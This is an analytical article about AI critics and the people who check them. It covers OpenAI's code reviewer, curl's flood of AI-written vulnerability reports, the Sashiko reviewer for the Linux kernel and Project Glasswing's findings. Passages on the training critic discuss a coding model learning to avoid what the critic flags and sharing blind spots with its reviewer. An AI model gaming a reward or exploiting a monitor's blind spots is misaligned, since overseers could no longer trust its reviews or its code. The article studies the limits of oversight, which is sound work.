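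One of the proposed safeguards also has no effect. The third display is supposed to escalate very uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold of 0.09. But it defines "very uncertain" as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, so every alert in that range is already above the threshold.

The 10-to-1 ratio is only an example, and it is probably too low for a successful break-in. Yang and colleagues found that it took 53 days on average to investigate and understand an attack afterwards, while an analyst may be able to close a false alert in minutes. The ratio matters because so few alerts are about successful attacks. If an alert has a 0.01% chance of being about a successful attack, checking it is worthwhile only if missing an attack would be more than 10,000 times as bad as spending the time on a check.

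Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test the displays on 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners. Each person would judge the same alerts with all three displays, in shuffled order, and would not learn which answers were right. The study could show whether people follow the recommendations, although some may remember alerts they have already seen.

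## What happens when AI critics are deployed

Researchers who test a critic by planting errors know which critiques are right. Nobody knows this in advance when a critic is released for ordinary work, so developers mostly measure how people respond to it. Who checks the critiques also depends on where the critic is deployed. Inside a company it is usually whoever wrote the code, who benefits from a correct critique, while in open-source software it is often a volunteer who didn't ask for one.

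### OpenAI's code reviewer

The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues trained comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside OpenAI. They put precision ahead of recall because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms, and because even a low rate of false alarms takes up a lot of time at this volume. If one pull request in ten drew a false alarm that took ten minutes to dismiss, developers would spend almost 1,700 hours a day on them.

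Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, which made reviews fast but caused avoidable mistakes. Suppose a developer removes a check that a date is valid. A critic that sees only this change may report a bug, even though the function that supplies the date already rejects invalid ones. A critic with access to all of the project's files can look up that function. If it can also run code, it can test what happens with an invalid date.

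OpenAI had people judge AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms, but only by missing more bugs. OpenAI's earlier critic, CriticGPT, was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for this kind of use.

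#### Why acceptance isn't precision

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding model, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests.

Authors sometimes change code that isn't broken and ignore bugs that are real, so none of these percentages is the reviewer's precision. Suppose authors change their code after 53 of 100 comments. If 8 of the changes were unnecessary and 17 of the 47 ignored comments were right, precision is 62%. If 23 changes were unnecessary and only 2 of the ignored comments were right, precision is 32%.

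Codex often helps authors at OpenAI make the suggested change, which also gives them a reason to accept doubtful comments. When a fix takes a minute and a check takes an hour, accepting the comment can be sensible even if it may well be wrong, so the acceptance rate depends partly on how easy the fixes are.

Correct comments can also look wrong. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that several times she thought a comment on her own old code was mistaken and found out only after an hour's work that it was right. An author with less time would have ignored the comment, and it would have counted against the reviewer in the statistics. She also said that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found this hard to do for code they didn't maintain.

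The gap between 46% and 53% is just as hard to interpret. The reviewer may be wrong more often about Codex's code, or people may care less about code they didn't write and abandon the pull request instead of fixing it.

OpenAI has two other indicators. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive, but someone who ignores a comment may not bother to react. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer cases of code needing a bug fix after being merged (accepted into the program). This measure is more relevant to an overseer because it counts problems that got past the reviewer. However, the models that write the code may have improved over the same period. A direct estimate of precision would require people who know the code to check a random sample of both accepted and ignored comments. Checking 200 comments at an hour each would take one person about five weeks.

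### Separate critics for training and for use

OpenAI trains its coding models with an over-sensitive critic, whose output nobody has to read, and uses a different critic to review code for people. A training critic can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. The deployed reviewer does, often from incomplete specifications, and many of its potential false alarms come from inferring the wrong intent.

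This is a good reason not to show people the training critic's output, but false alarms still do harm in training because each one lowers the reward for sound code. Random false alarms mostly slow down learning, but if they follow a pattern, the coding model learns to avoid whatever sets them off. A critic that objects whenever a function might fail could teach the model to wrap every function in code that catches errors and carries on, which makes real failures harder to notice. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that a model optimising too strongly for the critic's approval may write overly cautious or stylised code.

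Misses can do more damage. Suppose a coding model makes 90 common bugs and 10 unusual ones in every 1,000 changes, and the critic catches 95% of the common ones but only 20% of the unusual ones. Its recall is about 88%. If training then removes 80 of the common bugs and none of the unusual ones, the critic catches only about 58% of what is left. The code is much better, but a clean review is weaker evidence about the remaining bugs than the critic's original test results suggested. This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything. If the model also learned to make more of the bugs the critic misses, recall would fall further.

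A separate reviewer protects against this only if it notices different things from the training critic. At OpenAI, the reviewer and the coding model are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say there is no clean way to measure it. They compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues on Codex's pull requests and on people's, and so far find it similarly effective on both. But if Codex's bugs had become harder to spot, the reviewer could miss more of them while its remaining comments stayed just as useful, and the figures wouldn't include the bugs it missed.

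Another of their experiments gives some reason for caution. They varied how much computation the reviewer could use and measured how many known bugs it found. With a small fraction of the computation the coding model had used, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious bugs, and extra computation mainly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. But when they cut the computation, performance fell faster on code from the model than on code from people. The test used only bugs that people had already identified, so it can't show how well the reviewer finds bugs that everybody missed.

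Trębacz also sees people starting to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe to release. If the reviewer and the coding model do share blind spots, people who do this skip their own check when it is most needed, because both models can miss the same bug.

### curl and reports that are almost free to send

OpenAI runs its critic and also employs the people who check the critic's comments. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet with an estimated thirty billion installations, had no such control. In April 2019 they started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. Stenberg, who leads the project, explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* why it closed the bounty on January 31, 2026.

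The bounty worked well for its first five and a half years. Of the 477 reports submitted in that time, 15% described real vulnerabilities and another 19% described ordinary bugs. In 2025 the share of real vulnerabilities fell below 5%, and Stenberg judged about a fifth of that year's submissions to be "AI slop", meaning worthless reports generated with AI.

curl's bounty paid for real vulnerabilities and barely penalized false reports, so it encouraged guessing. The average reward was about $1,220, so even a report with a 5% chance of being right was worth about $60 to its sender. Three or four people read each report, usually for about half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. At half an hour each, the team spent 30 to 40 hours per real vulnerability when 5% of reports were right, compared with 10 to 13 hours when 15% were right. Some team members had only about three hours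 a week for curl.

Even before the surge, Stenberg noted that obvious rubbish took only minutes to reject, while a long, well-written false report could take much longer to refute. Reputation scores on HackerOne, the site that ran the bounty, were little help because a banned user could open a new account.

Some people suggested charging a fee to submit a report, so that critics would have money at stake. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would add work, and because a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. He chose to remove the reward instead. The reward can't fully explain the flood of reports, though, because HackerOne's data showed no comparable increase at other open-source projects with paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node.

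#### Better reports, and more of them

The poor reports then almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported in April that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, while reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all the reports involved AI.

The end of the bounty may have driven away some careless reporters, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, and Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes him saying the main reason was better tools. Reports also kept increasing after the payments ended, so the reward hadn't been the only reason people sent them.

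The better reports put more pressure on the curl team. A false report takes up time only until somebody rejects it, while a correct one also needs a patch, a search for when the bug first appeared, and a public advisory. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Daniel's week* that curl received 18 security reports on one day in May, as many as it used to get in two months. By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with about 12 a year before the surge.

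In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The OpenJS Foundation, which handles security advisories for many JavaScript projects, paused its own security work from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency came up during that pause. A pause lets volunteers rest, but they still have to answer the reports afterwards, and three quiet weeks are weak evidence that the next pause would be equally safe.

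#### Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email

In November 2026 curl's maintainers received a batch of reports they had requested by joining OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects for security problems. The first email listed 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of them marked as low severity. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts, which the table compares with those on earlier reports. The middle row is approximate because it combines averages from different parts of 2026.

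| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Other bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, 2019–2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2026, before OSS Scanner | about 15% | about 43% | about 42% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

OSS Scanner's reports alleged vulnerabilities in curl. Only 11% of them were right about that, though 91% identified a real bug of some kind. The team had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

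The reports came with reproducers, small programs or instructions that trigger the problem. Writing one used to take a human reporter a lot of work, so asking for one discouraged careless reports. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that producing one is now "just a prompt or two". A reproducer still makes it easy to confirm that something happens, but it doesn't show that the problem matters. Many AI-found bugs occur only with a strange combination of options that no real user is likely to choose, and the maintainers have to make that judgment.

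One of the 45 reports recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. An overseer who accepted all of them without checking would have fixed five minor vulnerabilities and created a new one.

Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if the findings remain this trivial. Under the threshold model, leaving would be reasonable even for a critic that is right 91% of the time, because a critique isn't worth checking when the check takes more effort than the problem justifies. But the team can't ignore low-severity reports. If it refuses to issue a CVE (a public identifier) for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body can issue one.

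Since October 26, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that others can help to assess and fix them. Each report still takes the same total work. Public reports also give attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users have a fix. Stenberg accepts that risk for lesser flaws but keeps reports of serious ones private.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Linux developers have had a similar argument over critiques of new code. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) announced that the AI reviewer Sashiko was reviewing every change sent to the main kernel mailing list, with Google paying for the computing. The kernel project pays nothing for the critiques, but reading and answering them takes time.

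Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management, soon proposed requiring authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback. According to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*, other maintainers objected, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes. In a reply to Gushchin, Stoakes said he would fix some bugs Sashiko had found in his own code, but he wanted fewer false positives before his part of the kernel adopted the tool.

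Morton and Stoakes were partly arguing about what to count. As bexelbie describes it, Morton pointed to a hit rate of about 60%, and Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were right. These shares can differ widely. If each review made three comments and each comment had an independent 26% chance of being right, about 60% of reviews would contain at least one correct comment. An author who had to answer every comment would then reply to about three false alarms for each real bug.

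Sashiko's developers give a more favourable estimate in its documentation. Based on limited manual checks, they put false positives "well within 20% range" and say most of those fall in a grey zone. They may count a comment about confusing code as partly right when a busy author would consider it a waste of time.

Sashiko's developers tested its recall on changes that had entered the kernel with bugs that somebody later fixed. Sashiko found about half of those bugs. Human reviewers had missed all of them, so the result shows that Sashiko can add to human review. The documentation also describes the result as in some sense better than human reviewers, but the test can't support that comparison because it included only bugs that reviewers had missed. A fair comparison would include the bugs that people caught, some of which Sashiko might miss.

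Whether replies should be mandatory depends on the stakes as well as precision. At 26% precision, answering every comment is worthwhile if a real bug does enough harm to outweigh the effort of about four replies. Many kernel bugs easily do, so Morton could be right about the benefit even if Stoakes is right about the noise. But a maintainer with a full queue must give up other work to read the replies, and that work might prevent more bugs.

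curl's experience with AI reviewers of pull requests has been better. Stenberg says their comments are worth addressing more often than not and are easy to dismiss when they are wrong. At curl, people can dismiss a bad comment without having to justify themselves, and the project runs about 200 automated tests on each change before anyone spends time on it.

#### Can false alarms add bugs?

Most calculations treat a false alarm as a waste of time. A reader in an LWN discussion pointed out that it can also persuade a developer to break working code. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, replied that this seemed overblown, since Sashiko rarely made a definite claim that was wrong. Another developer, calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, described letting himself be confused by the suggested fixes that came with a correct report.

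A rough calculation supports Paf. Suppose 26 of 100 comments are right and developers fix 20 of the bugs they identify. The 74 false alarms would have to cause 20 new bugs, or about one for every four false alarms, for the reviewer to do as much harm as good. That seems unlikely if most developers test their changes. A single false alarm could still do serious harm. Acting on the OSS Scanner report, for example, would have added a vulnerability to curl. A developer who accepts a critique should therefore review the resulting change as carefully as any other.

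### Checking and fixing the flaws from Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security project, has produced the largest public record of people checking flaws found by AI. It began in April 2026 and gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source software with its models. It publishes a running count (Anthropic, 2026), shown here as of November 2.

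| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms reviewed only a sixth of the candidate findings and judged 94.2% of those to be valid. Anthropic gives priority to findings of high or critical severity, so the sample isn't random, and the rate among the other 31,590 candidates could be quite different.

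"Valid" also covers more than a maintainer might expect. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Security analysts would call many of the "won't fix" findings benign triggers. The 94.2% therefore measures how often the reported bug exists, and is much weaker evidence that the maintainer should spend time on it.

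In a first test on curl in May, Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, Stenberg's team agreed with one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. Five findings are too few to estimate Mythos's precision, but they show why overseers shouldn't treat a critic's "confirmed" label as verification.

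#### Exaggerated severity

The models were less reliable at judging how severe a flaw was. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical by May. They judged 90.6% of these to be valid, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for published findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

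The maintainers know better how people use their software, but they may have a reason to play down its flaws. An overseer who used Claude's rating to estimate the loss from ignoring a critique (L) would too often put these findings ahead of other work. Overseers can use the comparison to correct for the exaggeration by treating a "high" from this critic as only somewhat more likely than not to be high.

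#### How few is few?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes for the 37,966 findings, which would be 0.6%. Poireault (2026) also reported 217 fixes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic counts 629 patches for the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received, or 12%.

The second percentage is a better measure of how maintainers respond, because they can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. VulnCheck took its 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, which shows details of a finding only after a waiting period. This delay may explain part of the difference between the counts. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts in *Glasswing* and also concluded that only part of VulnCheck's criticism holds up. He adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, since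 companies such as Microsoft can fix flaws in their own products without announcing them.

Even 12% leaves a long queue of reports. In May, when 75 of 530 serious flaws had patches, Anthropic expected many more to follow soon. More did, but maintainers have since received new reports much faster than they have released fixes. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, but a delayed report can arrive after the flaw is fixed. Garrity counted 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

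By November, 63% of the findings sent to maintainers had not been checked first by the outside firms. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, as curl's did, and those who know the code well may be able to judge them faster than an outside firm. But a small project with one volunteer might have to rely on the outside check.

Companies that scan their own code seem to fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. Customers of a scanning product that Anthropic sells patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic thinks this is largely because they were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A customer also chooses how much to scan and pays for the checks itself, so it has a reason to stop when its staff can't keep up. Anthropic says the product has Claude try to disprove its own findings and then gives each one a confidence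 rating. Customers could test those ratings by recording how many findings at each level turn out to be right.

### The cost of hurried fixes

Once an overseer knows a critique is correct, delaying the fix is dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so maintainers have less time to release a fix. In May, Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them.

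Patches can also cause failures. In October 2026, AI helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and organisations hurried to update. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, that the updates led to some limited outages and delays. On November 17, an internal US National Security Agency network for classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the agency.

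Clayton's statement is the only evidence that links this outage to an AI-found flaw, and the agency spoke of routine maintenance. The other failures that month are weaker examples. Microsoft traced an outage of its email and office software partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, but said AI wasn't the cause. The government and the companies found no sign that the outages were connected. Microsoft's case shows that a defective fix can go unnoticed for months, so a short test might not have caught it.

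In the threshold model, the risk of an outage is part of R, the loss from fixing a real error. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and a day of testing would remove 80% of that risk. The test saves $4,000 on average. If an attack through the flaw would do $1 million of damage, waiting a day is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack that day is below 0.4%. The organisation should usually install the patch at once if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, but it should test first if the flaw is obscure and nobody has attacked it. It can also install the patch on a few machines first, which protects those machines immediately and limits the damage if the patch is bad.

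In October, curl's maintainers brought their next release forward by a few weeks because of a report of a significant flaw, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, none urgent enough to change the schedule.
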